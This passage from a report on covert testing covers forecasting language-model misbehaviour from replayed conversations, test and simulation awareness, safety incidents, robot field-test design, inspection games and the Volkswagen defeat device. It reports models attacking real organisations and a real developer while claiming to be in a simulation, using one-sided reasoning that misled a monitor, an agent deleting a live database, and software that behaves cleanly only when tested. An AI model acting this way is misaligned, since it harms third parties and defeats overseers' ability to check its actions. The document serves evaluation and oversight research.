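Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Recalculating from the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4 gives a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change.

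The team's planned statistical test also found no overall gain over assuming unchanged rates (*p* = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis had somewhat favoured the simulation, but a copying error had given one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues corrected the error even though this made their method look worse.

The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. Its forecast was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Engineers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't choose the better method for each kind.

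The simulation was also good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past. These tests cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. Across 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the existing tests seven times. Three of the existing tests' six misses were for extremism. The tests had found no failures of this kind in either the old or the new model, so they could not predict a change.

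The worst forecast was for the browser trick, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The trick was 21 times as common in use as the simulation had predicted. To find the causes of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. Apart from chance, any difference between those replies and GPT-5.4's behaviour in use had to come from the replay's technical set-up. The team then compared those replies with the ones GPT-5.4 gave when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed the effect of changes in what people asked and how the conversation had gone so far.

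Most of the largest errors came from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the software generating the replayed replies differed from the software serving real users, and has since fixed this.

A good forecast does not prove that the grader is right, because the same grader scores the replies before and after release. If it always misses a certain kind of lie, both the forecast and the result will omit those lies.

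### Agents and simulated tools

An agent's actions change things outside the conversation, while a chat reply usually does not. An agent fixing a program may make hundreds of tool calls to read and edit files, run tests and contact other computers, and each result can depend on earlier calls. If engineers replay such a session with live tools, the new model could delete the data or leak the secrets that the test was meant to protect, but if they provide no tools, the replay ends at the first call.

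Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses. They gave this simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call can receive an identical response, including any error message
- a copy of the program's files as they were at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that don't need the network
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
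- read-only access to network services, which lets the simulator look things up but not change them

They tested it on sessions from about 120,000 uses of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. A judge, GPT-5.4, received the start of a session with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

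This result is strong, with some qualifications. The team improved the simulator against this particular judge over eight rounds, although it also strengthened the judge. GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so it may have missed patterns typical of its own output. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had a complete record of the code. Those sessions may be easier to simulate than other work.

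The simulator also has less information to work from when the new model acts differently from the old one. If the old agent never emailed a customer and the new one does, the simulator has to invent the customer's reply. Re-simulated driving has the same weakness.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Engineers could replay more of the conversations where they expect trouble and correct for the imbalance with weights, as in off-policy evaluation, but only if they know which conversations those are.

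Like any shadow run, a replay also includes only requests that people made to the old system, so it would reveal little about how a model that can newly book flights handles people's money. Usage changes for other reasons too. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

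The replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how the new model gradually influences a user. Encouraging emotional dependence, for example, may take many turns. GPT-5.4 encouraged it three times as often as the simulation predicted, though faults in the replay's set-up could also explain the difference.

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its conversations. WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a partial substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

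### Imitating the surroundings

Some dangerous situations are too rare to find in the logs, so testers have to invent them and make them look real. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. They built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by studying the requests the real program sends. Another language model simulated the user and the tools.

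The team first tested whether models could distinguish the imitation from real sessions when it ran ordinary tasks based on the institute's own work. Each model was shown a real session and an imitation and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the models could tell the two apart when the imitation offered an opportunity for sabotage. Their output often described the situation as unusually sensitive.

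Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as fake-looking tool responses, from awareness that comes from the task. Better imitation reduces only the first kind. Similarly, a more lifelike mannequin would not stop the delivery robot from recognizing a test if it met a child in the road only on the day before each software release. Suspicion that comes from the task does less harm if the same task would also arouse it in real use, because the test then still represents that use.

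Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and ran the tested model inside the real Claude Code or the equivalent programs from OpenAI and Google. Their software intercepts the program's messages and supplies simulated responses. They measured how often a model ranked the test as more realistic than a real session. A rate of 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart. Using the real program raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were not statistically significant.

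In a second technique, a copy of the tested model criticises each simulated step and chooses the most realistic version. With both techniques, GPT-5.5's figure reached 9%. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed below 20% with either technique alone, even when the tests began with users' first messages from 50 real coding sessions. The near-perfect imitation in the institute's earlier study may therefore not fool newer models, though the two studies used different sessions and questions.

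Greater realism also changed the results, showing that a crude test can make a model look better or worse than it is. Sonnet 4.6 refused when a crude test made the harm obvious, but was more likely to go along with it when the harm was hidden in routine work in a realistic test. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in the realistic tests because they rarely created the situations that had prompted those steps.

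### When an agent takes the real world for a test

The copy of GPT-5.2 that judged conversations mistook about one in 19 real conversations for a test. Many of these came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, and the mistake did no harm. The same mistake could be dangerous if an agent in control made it and concluded that its actions would have no real consequences.

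Test awareness can make a system look safer or more dangerous, depending on what the system recognises. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, because nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, call the first evaluation awareness and the second simulation awareness. A model can have one without the other. In *SayDo*, Alt found that models controlling a simulated robot arm rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic.

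The clearest cases of the reverse error come from tests that accidentally reached the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

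Anthropic first explained that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In a later assessment, the company wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The incidents also differed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded it had reached a replica of the entire internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary.

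Replays helped investigators test whether that belief explained the behaviour. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from saved points in its session with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar after a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. The model continued from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 statements that the developer was real or that the model was on the real internet. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked separately it usually answered that this would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in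 three of 25 runs.

Its arguments were also one-sided. It often argued that the developer must be fictional because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many real projects have. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave, all supporting the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably to finish the task. If they are right, the stated belief was partly an excuse, and more realistic surroundings would not have prevented the attack. However, the replays were simulations, so a model that doubted they were real was correct.

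In all of these incidents, the models were in a test and were wrong only about its consequences. Evidence from ordinary use is more limited. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of its employees' sampled Codex conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a later OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in internal use. The models and measures differ, so these figures don't show a trend, and none shows that the mistake caused harm.

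A similar error did cause harm at a company called PocketOS. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups. When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging area, a copy used for trying out changes. The agent did not say it thought it was in a test, and an explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of what caused the action. The mistake was still similar, because the agent treated a real system as one where errors don't matter.

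Such reasoning can also mislead the people and programs that check an agent's work. In the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The model had repeatedly written that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as allowed. Reviewers should therefore judge the actions in any log before they read the agent's explanation.

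Testers should be equally careful about dismissing a failure because the model called the test fake. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) that the model correctly identified some flaws in its simulated surroundings but also cited others that did not exist. A model that cites nonexistent flaws in a simulation might also cite them in real use.

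The delivery robot would make the equivalent error if it took a real child for a mannequin. The risk may be higher if a language model directs the robot and its training included many staged emergencies with props. The makers can look for this error in shadow mode, where it can't hurt anyone, by searching the log for real people whom the software classified as dummies or described in its reasoning as part of a test. They can also train and instruct the robot to stop for anything that looks like a child, so that the child's safety doesn't depend on the robot guessing correctly.

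## Planning an unannounced field test

Testers can learn from a shadow run that the delivery robot's new software mistakes children for mannequins, but not whether the robot stops in time when that software is in control. Suppose the makers have released the software and want to test this on the street without telling the robot or its remote operators. Their plan has eight steps, and each can fail in a way that leaves traces.

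| Step | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a behaviour with a clear pass and fail | The rule leaves room for argument | Scorers disagree about the same recording |
| 2. Take an ordinary robot | Someone prepares it beforehand | Tested robots had more recent repairs or cleaning than the rest of the fleet |
| 3. Choose times and places at random | Testers favour convenient ones | An outsider can predict the next test from the earlier ones |
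| 4. Limit who knows | Word gets out | Operators react faster during the test period, even on shifts without a test |
| 5. Stage the event | The props or actors look wrong | The robot's log labels the "child" as an object |
| 6. Keep a hidden means of stopping it | The stop comes too early or too late | Many tests end without a verdict, or the robot hits the prop |
| 7. Record independently | The camera misses the decisive second | The outside recording has gaps or contradicts the robot's log |
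| 8. Check whether anyone recognised the test | Testers take silence for ignorance | Nobody ever reports a suspicion, not even a false one |

### Choosing what, where and when

"The robot drives safely near children" is too vague to score. A usable rule would be that a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s stops at least half a metre short of a child-sized dummy that slides into its path three metres ahead. The makers should first confirm on a closed track that the brakes can manage this. Otherwise the robot could fail on the street because the task was impossible.

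Testers can choose the robot, time and place together by listing every hour that every robot is due to work and drawing from the list at random. Streets that the robots use more then get proportionally more tests. The robot should go out with whatever dirt is on its lenses that day.

Some of the tests drawn will be unusable, for example because a school is letting out nearby. Testers have to drop those, so the results won't cover such places. They should also count postponements. If they put off half of the tests that fall on wet days, the results will underrepresent wet weather.

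### Keeping the secret

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets detailed rules for unannounced security tests at banks in the European Union. Hired attackers try to break into a bank's live systems without its security staff knowing, because staff who expected an attack would probably be more alert than usual. A "control team" inside the bank runs the test and should be as small as possible. The only others who may know are the bank's management body, the attackers, the firm that researches likely threats and the supervising authority, and they use a code name where possible.

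The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. A long window limits the damage from a leak, because a rumour that a test will happen some time this quarter is hard to act on.

The regulation also requires that the control team be told if an employee detects the attack. The team must then contain any escalation and propose a way to continue the test in secret, which the authority must approve. The team's leader can suspend the test if it threatens serious damage or disruption. Afterwards, the security staff learn what happened, and within ten weeks they and the attackers replay both sides' actions together.

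The robot's makers need a similar arrangement. A remote operator who sees the robot hit what looks like a child will call an ambulance, so someone who knows about the test should be able to intercept the call.

### Staging, stopping and recording

Health researchers have long sent standardised patients, who are trained people pretending to be ill, to doctors and pharmacists who don't know when the visits will take place. For *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, researchers in Pakistan recruited members of the public instead of professional actors, to make the visits more realistic. They trained 32 people and, after dry runs, used 23. The robot's makers could also do dry runs, trying out their dummy and actors on colleagues who haven't seen them before.

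The system should also be doing ordinary work before the test event. In early versions of *SayDo*, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately, so Alt placed one or two harmless tasks from the same shift before each hazardous one. Similarly, a delivery robot should encounter the dummy during an ordinary delivery, not after an unexplained detour.

A hidden stop is hard to design because the tester has so little time to trigger it. A robot that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 cm to stop from 1.5 m/s. To pass, it must stop 50 cm short of the dummy, so it must start braking at least 87.5 cm away. A tester who intervenes before that point won't learn whether the robot would have braked in time. But if the remote stop takes 0.2 seconds to act, the robot rolls another 30 cm before braking, so the tester must trigger the stop at least 67.5 cm from the dummy to prevent contact. That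 leaves a 20 cm window, which the robot crosses in 0.13 seconds, too fast for a person to react. The makers need either an automatic trigger or a dummy soft enough to hit.

A person still needs a stop button in case a real pedestrian walks into the scene. If every robot in the fleet has the same stop device, its presence doesn't reveal the test. When the test uses an actor beside the robot's path, it may be enough for her to step back onto the kerb as if she had changed her mind. For *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, researchers in China similarly taught standardised patients set phrases for refusing invasive procedures, which kept them safe without exposing the test.

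The test needs a record separate from the robot's own log, because a robot that fails to detect the dummy will also fail to log it. A camera in a parked van would be enough, with its clock synchronised to the robot's. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, the standardised patients saved screenshots of their online consultations so that the scoring didn't depend on anyone's memory.

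### Checking whether anyone recognised the test

The same telemedicine study did the last step poorly. The researchers put the detection rate at zero because no doctor voiced suspicion, but doctors can suspect a visit without saying so. In *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients* (2004), researchers surveyed trainee doctors after sending each of them two simulated problem drinkers, and counted 45 of 104 visits as detected.

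A better method is to ask for specific reports. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, pharmacists telephoned the researchers whenever they suspected a covert visit and gave the date, the time and the drug they had dispensed. These details let the researchers separate correct suspicions from false ones. Suppose the robot's operators report a suspicion on 40% of shifts with a test. If they also report one on 30% of ordinary shifts, they are mostly guessing, but if they report one on only 2%, something is revealing the tests to them.

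The pharmacy researchers planned to drop any visit that a pharmacist had detected. Dropping these visits removes some contaminated results but can skew the rest. If operators mostly recognise tests in daylight, the remaining tests will mostly be at night. The makers should report results with and without the recognised tests. Souly and colleagues had a similar problem, because the software running their tests could rewind a conversation and try again when the model became suspicious. They reported suspicion for the last attempt, for any attempt and as an average over all attempts.

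Testers can't survey a robot about whether it suspected a test unless a language model directs it. In that case, the makers can search the model's reasoning for stated suspicion, ask the model afterwards, or train a probe on its internal activity. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes searching the reasoning, with live traffic as the baseline.

These methods can give different results. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau studied six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). In every model, a probe could partly separate test questions from ordinary messages, yet at least 93.9% of the answers to test questions contained no sign of suspicion. The correlation between the probe's score and the stated suspicion on individual questions stayed below 0.19.

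The probe may not be the more accurate of the two. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that standard probes learn from exam-style questions and casual chats, which differ in format as well as purpose, so a probe may detect only the format. The paper separates format from purpose by including tests in casual form and real requests in exam form. The robot's makers could do the same by leaving a dummy beside a shop door on days without a test. If the probe reports a test whenever a dummy is in view, it is detecting the dummy rather than the test.

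Testers can also mislead themselves by relying on a single check of whether a system suspects a test. Ivanov, who builds realistic tests for language models, observed in an online comment that one set of measures worked well at reducing how often models said they suspected a test, but the models still identified the conversations as tests when asked. If testers refine their props until the robot's reasoning stops mentioning tests, the robot may still recognize the test.

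The most direct check for any robot, with or without language, is again to vary a suspected cue, this time at random. *Incognito standardized patients for studying healthcare stigma* describes visits in which researchers randomly varied the patients' attributes to see how each attribute changed the way staff treated the patients. The makers could hide the dummy's string in a random half of the tests. If the robot stops more often when the string is visible, its passes in the visible-string tests are poor evidence that it would stop for a real child.

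### Why emergencies give the test away

All of this may fail for emergencies, even with a perfect dummy, because real ones are so rare. Let *r* be the number of real emergencies per hour of operation and *t* the number of staged ones. Over *H* hours, the robot meets *tH* staged emergencies and *rH* real ones on average, so the probability that any given emergency is a test is

- P(test | emergency) = *tH* / (*tH* + *rH*) = *t* / (*t* + *r*)

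If real emergencies occur once per 10,000 hours and the makers stage one per 1,000 hours, the share of emergencies that are staged is 0.001 / 0.0011, or 91%. Software that treated every emergency as a test would be right that often without detecting anything unusual about the test dummy.

To exploit this, the software must have learned the two rates. A single robot working ten hours a day encounters a real emergency less than once in two and a half years, so it can't learn them from its own experience. But if the makers train the next version on the whole fleet's recordings, including the staged emergencies, that version could learn them. The makers should therefore keep test recordings out of the training data. Training in a simulator has the same effect as training on test recordings, but stronger, because every emergency there is artificial. A language model might not need any training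 on fleet data. Souly and colleagues point out that models are probably not yet used for many high-stakes tasks, so a model that had this information could reasonably treat any such task as a likely test.

Visible cues add to the problem. Their strength is the likelihood ratio *L*, the probability of seeing the cue in a staged emergency divided by the probability of seeing it in a real one. The odds that an emergency is a test are then

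- odds = (*t* / *r*) × *L*

Results from language models suggest how large *L* can be. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a copy of GPT-5.2 was about 18 times as likely to give a verdict of "test" for a traditional test as for a real conversation, so *L* was about 18. If the robot could recognise props that well, the odds in the example would rise from 10:1 to 180:1, a probability of 99.4%.

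It is hard to avoid giving the system some cue that it is being tested. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) states that systematically testing situations in which a robot may harm people is neither ethical nor legal, so testers have to use something other than a child in real danger.

The makers could stage emergencies less often, but the test would then take longer. As with the braking software, they need 59 staged emergencies without a failure to show a success rate of at least 95%. The table assumes a fleet of 100 robots that each work ten hours a day.

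| Staged emergencies | Probability of a test, no visible cue | Probability of a test, cue with *L* = 18 | Time to stage 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 91% | 99.4% | 2 months |
| One per 10,000 hours | 50% | 95% | 19 months |
| One per 100,000 hours | 9% | 64% | 16 years |
| One per 180,000 hours | 5% | 50% | 29 years |

A test with a convincing dummy would need 19 months to leave the robot with even odds that an emergency is staged, while one with a poor dummy would need 29 years, so better props matter far more than they may seem to. A larger fleet also helps, because concealment depends on the ratio of staged to real emergencies, not the number staged. With a thousand robots, testers could stage 59 emergencies in a tenth of the time at the same odds.

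Another solution is to test a more common event. If pedestrians cut across the robot's path once an hour and the makers stage one such crossing per 100 hours, only 1% of crossings are tests. Among crossings with a cue as strong as the one above, 15% are tests. The fleet would complete 59 tests in six days. This would be good evidence that the robot gives way to pedestrians, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a child who runs out from behind a van.

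### If the robot suspects a test everywhere

A robot's strong suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself invalidate the result. If the dummy is so realistic that *L* is exactly 1, the robot's suspicion is 91% in both staged and real emergencies, so it affects the robot's behavior equally in both. Souly and colleagues apply the same argument to suspicion that comes from a language model's task. Ivanov likewise calls suspicion during real use an acceptable by-product, provided that models can't tell tests from real use.

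The argument is sound, but its condition is hard to meet. If the software changes its behaviour at some threshold of suspicion, a weak cue can be enough to tip it. Suppose a robot takes extra care whenever it judges a test at least 90% likely. At 91%, it passes every test. Suppose also that a real emergency is twice as likely as a staged one to include a parent's shout. Hearing a shout then halves the odds of a test from 10:1 to 5:1, or 83%, and the robot stops taking extra care in many of the emergencies where it matters.

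The result may also become outdated. If the makers cut back to one staged emergency per 100,000 hours after a successful year, the probability that an emergency is a test falls to 9%. Software that keeps learning, or that the makers retrain on newer recordings, could adjust to the new rate and drive differently. The argument also covers only emergencies that testers can imitate. No tester will reproduce a serious road accident with injured people, so a robot that meets one can reasonably conclude that it's real, and its earlier passes are weak evidence of how it will behave.

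If the robot constantly suspects it is being tested and so mistakes real children for dummies, a covert test would at least reveal this, because the robot would also fail to stop for the dummy.

### How often to check

Besides measuring the robot, unannounced checks can deter people from breaking rules, and a branch of game theory deals with how many checks that takes. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following rules that it could gain from breaking.

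Suppose the robot's makers hire a contractor to run robots in another city. By switching off the speed limiter, the contractor can make extra deliveries worth £20 per shift. The penalty, if an unannounced check catches this, is £400. In the simplest version of the game, set out by Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, the contractor keeps the gain either way, so the average profit from cheating is

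- gain − (share of shifts checked × penalty)

If cheating gains £20 per shift and the penalty when caught is £400, checking 4% of shifts gives an average penalty of £16, so cheating still earns £4 per shift on average. Checking 6% raises the average penalty to £24, so cheating loses £4. The break-even rate is the gain divided by the penalty, here 5%.

This assumes the contractor can't tell which shifts the makers will check. If the contractor recognises half the checks in time to switch the limiter back on, the break-even rate nearly doubles, to 9.5%. If the contractor recognises all of them, no rate of checking is high enough.

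Paradoxically, a larger penalty in this game reduces checking but not cheating. Suppose a check costs the makers £30 and catching a violation is worth £300 to them. Checking then pays only if the contractor cheats on more than 10% of shifts. If both sides respond to each other in this way, the only stable outcome is cheating on 10% of shifts and checks on 5%. Doubling the penalty from £400 to £800 halves the checks to 2.5% and leaves the cheating at 10%, because the makers check less when each check deters more. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that penalties regain some of their effect in small populations whose members copy each other's successes.

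The makers can escape the paradox by committing in advance to a random inspection schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), which builds on work from the 1960s, shows that if an inspector commits to a suitable schedule of this kind, the other party does best to obey the rules as long as inspections remain. The makers could announce that they will check 6% of shifts, without saying which, and keep checking at that rate even when they find nothing.

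The condition "as long as inspections remain" matters if the contractor can track how many checks are left. Suppose the makers can make one visible check in three shifts, and the contractor would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain by cheating successfully. Under von Stengel's formula, the makers should check the first shift with a probability of 1/4, the second with a probability of 1/3 if they haven't used the check yet, and the third if they still haven't used it. After the check, the contractor can cheat without being caught. Checking each shift independently with a probability of 6% avoids this problem because the contractor can't learn anything about future checks from past ones, but the makers can't be sure how many checks they will have to pay for.

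All of this assumes a party that wants the gain, has some idea of the penalty and how often checks happen, and chooses accordingly. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, separate inspection games from quality control and the prevention of random accidents, where no adversary acts strategically. The contractor fits the model, but a neural network that stops only for a familiar animation doesn't, because it gains nothing by failing to stop for a real child and doesn't weigh the penalty. Doubling the number of tests would double the evidence about such a network but would not deter it. It would also make an emergency a stronger sign of a test.

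Retraining brings the software somewhat closer to the model. Ishikawa and Fontanari also analyse players who don't reason, among whom the most successful strategy spreads. If the makers discard every version that fails a covert test, versions that pass will spread in much the same way, including any that pass only because they respond to the dummy's string. A language model that reasons about getting caught is closer still to the contractor, but nobody knows what it would count as a gain or a penalty, so the makers can't calculate how often they would need to check it to deter it.

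## What unannounced tests have caught, and how they were given away

Volkswagen cheated in official emissions tests of its diesel cars for at least six years, much like a contractor who switches off a speed limiter between inspections. A small university team exposed the gap between the cars' laboratory and road emissions by testing them on ordinary roads.

### The road measurements

In November 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, asked for bids to test diesel cars sold in the United States. West Virginia University's emissions research centre won the contract. According to the centre's timeline (CAFEE, 2019), the council wanted to show European lawmakers that low emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, were feasible, and was not looking for cheating.

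*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers rented two cars from separate agencies and got a third from a private owner, so the manufacturers had no chance to prepare them. The researchers checked each car for faults, fitted it with portable instruments and drove it on five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also had two of the cars run on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory.

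| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on a mountain route (about 10 times) |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later made clear that cars A and B were both Volkswagens. The team also drove car B nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. It averaged 0.26 g/km, about 16 times its laboratory result.

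The design ruled out several innocent explanations. Cars A and B used the same batch of fuel in the laboratory as on the five routes, and the team checked the portable instruments against the laboratory's. The engines were already warm at the start of the road tests, which should have lowered their emissions.

One route through Los Angeles provided even better evidence because it closely followed the streets on which engineers had based the original US laboratory test. Traffic was slower than in the laboratory version, but car A still emitted at least 15 times the limit. If the only problem had been that road driving is more demanding than the laboratory test, the gap should have been much smaller on this route.

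The measurements still could not show the cause. Car C also exceeded the limit on the mountain route, and a steep climb can explain some excess without any cheating. Thompson and colleagues did not name the cars' makers and confined their conclusions to the three vehicles. On 3 September 2015, more than two years after the road tests, Volkswagen's engineers admitted using a "defeat device", the legal term for equipment or software that weakens emission controls outside the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency says in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that the cars emitted up to 40 times the standard in normal driving.

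The university's contract was worth only about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Three cars were enough because the gap was so large and because a car produces exhaust the whole time it is running. Testing how a delivery robot responds to emergencies is much slower, because its makers need the 59 staged emergencies calculated earlier and each one gives them one result.

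The road test was hardly hidden, since Car A carried two people and about 150 kg of equipment, including gas bottles. A program that checked the car's weight might have detected the test, but Volkswagen's software checked other things. A covert test only has to hide the cues that the system responds to, though testers seldom know in advance which ones those are.

### How the software recognised a test

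Scientific American lists four cues that Volkswagen's software used: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out how it combined them. They studied the software itself and technical documents from Bosch, which made the engine computer. The software worked in four steps:

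1. When the engine started, the software selected a clean mode if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140°C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Nearly every start met these conditions.
2. It then tracked how far the car had travelled at each moment and compared this with the distances expected in official tests. Each comparison allowed a band of distances. One version of the software had seven bands, and later versions had ten.
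3. Once the car had strayed outside every band, the software left the clean mode. It also did so after a set time or a set number of engine revolutions.
4. From 2009, three of the bands included a steering check. If the wheel stayed more than 20° from the centre for over a second, the software counted the car as outside those bands. A car on laboratory rollers does not need to steer.

The software detected tests without any understanding of them. Its documentation called the trigger for the clean mode the "acoustic condition", so an inspector relying on the labels might have thought it was about engine noise.

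The software started in the clean mode because the two possible mistakes had very different costs. Write *p* for the probability that a drive is a test, *c* for what it costs the manufacturer if the car runs cleanly on an ordinary drive, and *F* for the cost of failing a test. A manufacturer that wants to cheat as cheaply as possible should have the car run cleanly whenever

- *p* > *c* / (*c* + *F*)

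If clean running costs £1 per drive and a failed test costs £1 million, the car should run cleanly whenever the chance of a test is above about one in a million. As Contag and colleagues point out, a defeat device can often be wrong, provided it never mistakes a test for an ordinary drive.

One reliable cue can be enough to make a system behave differently under test. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so they missed the excess. The company had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars.

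A robot that followed the same logic would behave well in every familiar test and in most doubtful cases. It would misbehave only when it met something that tests never include. Making the test more realistic overall might not expose the robot if the test still lacked that one feature.

Even changing the right cue might not work. If a laboratory had suspected the steering check and turned the wheel during the standard US test, the car would, by Contag and colleagues' account, have left the three bands that included steering but stayed inside a stricter one that did not, so it would have kept running cleanly. To expose the software on the rollers, the laboratory would have had to change the pattern of speeds enough to leave every band. An ordinary drive does that even if the tester knows nothing about the software.

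Contag and colleagues also built a program to search for the defeat device in other versions of the software. It found a potential one in 406 of 926 versions spanning eight years. The search worked because they already knew what the device looked like in one car. It would be much less useful for a robot controlled by a neural network, which has no stored table of test speeds to look for.

### Europe's road tests

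The problem in Europe went well beyond one manufacturer. *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* (Meyer, Bernard and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that diesels approved under the two latest European standards emitted on average 4.1 and 4.5 times the NOx limit on the road. Some cars had a "thermal window", meaning that their emission controls worked fully only within a range of temperatures, such as 15 to 33°C. The controls could therefore work fully in a laboratory at room temperature but not on the road in winter.

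Such a car might have nothing like Volkswagen's test bands, but it still shows test awareness as this report uses the term. Courts have disagreed about how much more the law requires. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2022 that a thermal window of this kind is a prohibited defeat device, because temperatures outside it are normal in Europe.

An English judge defined defeat devices more narrowly in July 2026, after a trial that examined 20 sample vehicles from several manufacturers. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), she ruled that a defeat device must have the purpose of making the emission controls work differently when it senses the test. She rejected most of the main allegations, and the claimants' lawyers said they were considering an appeal. Road measurements alone could not prove a defeat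 device under her definition, because they show that a car emits more on the road but not that it senses the test.

Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a test on real roads as well as in the laboratory. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports checks on 117 cars by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limits. Most of the older diesels had exceeded their laboratory limits on the road, in some cases emitting several grams per kilometre.

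The road limits for diesels were looser than the laboratory limit of 0.08 g/km. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times that amount (0.168 g/km), then 1.43 times (0.114 g/km) and, from September 2023, 1.1 times (0.088 g/km). The worst older cars emitted far more than even the loosest of these limits.

This is good evidence that the road test made cars cleaner, but weaker evidence that cars no longer behave differently under test, because the rules specify which temperatures, altitudes and driving styles count. Meyer and colleagues note that the test leaves out some steep climbs and hard driving. A manufacturer could still let a car pollute more in those conditions.

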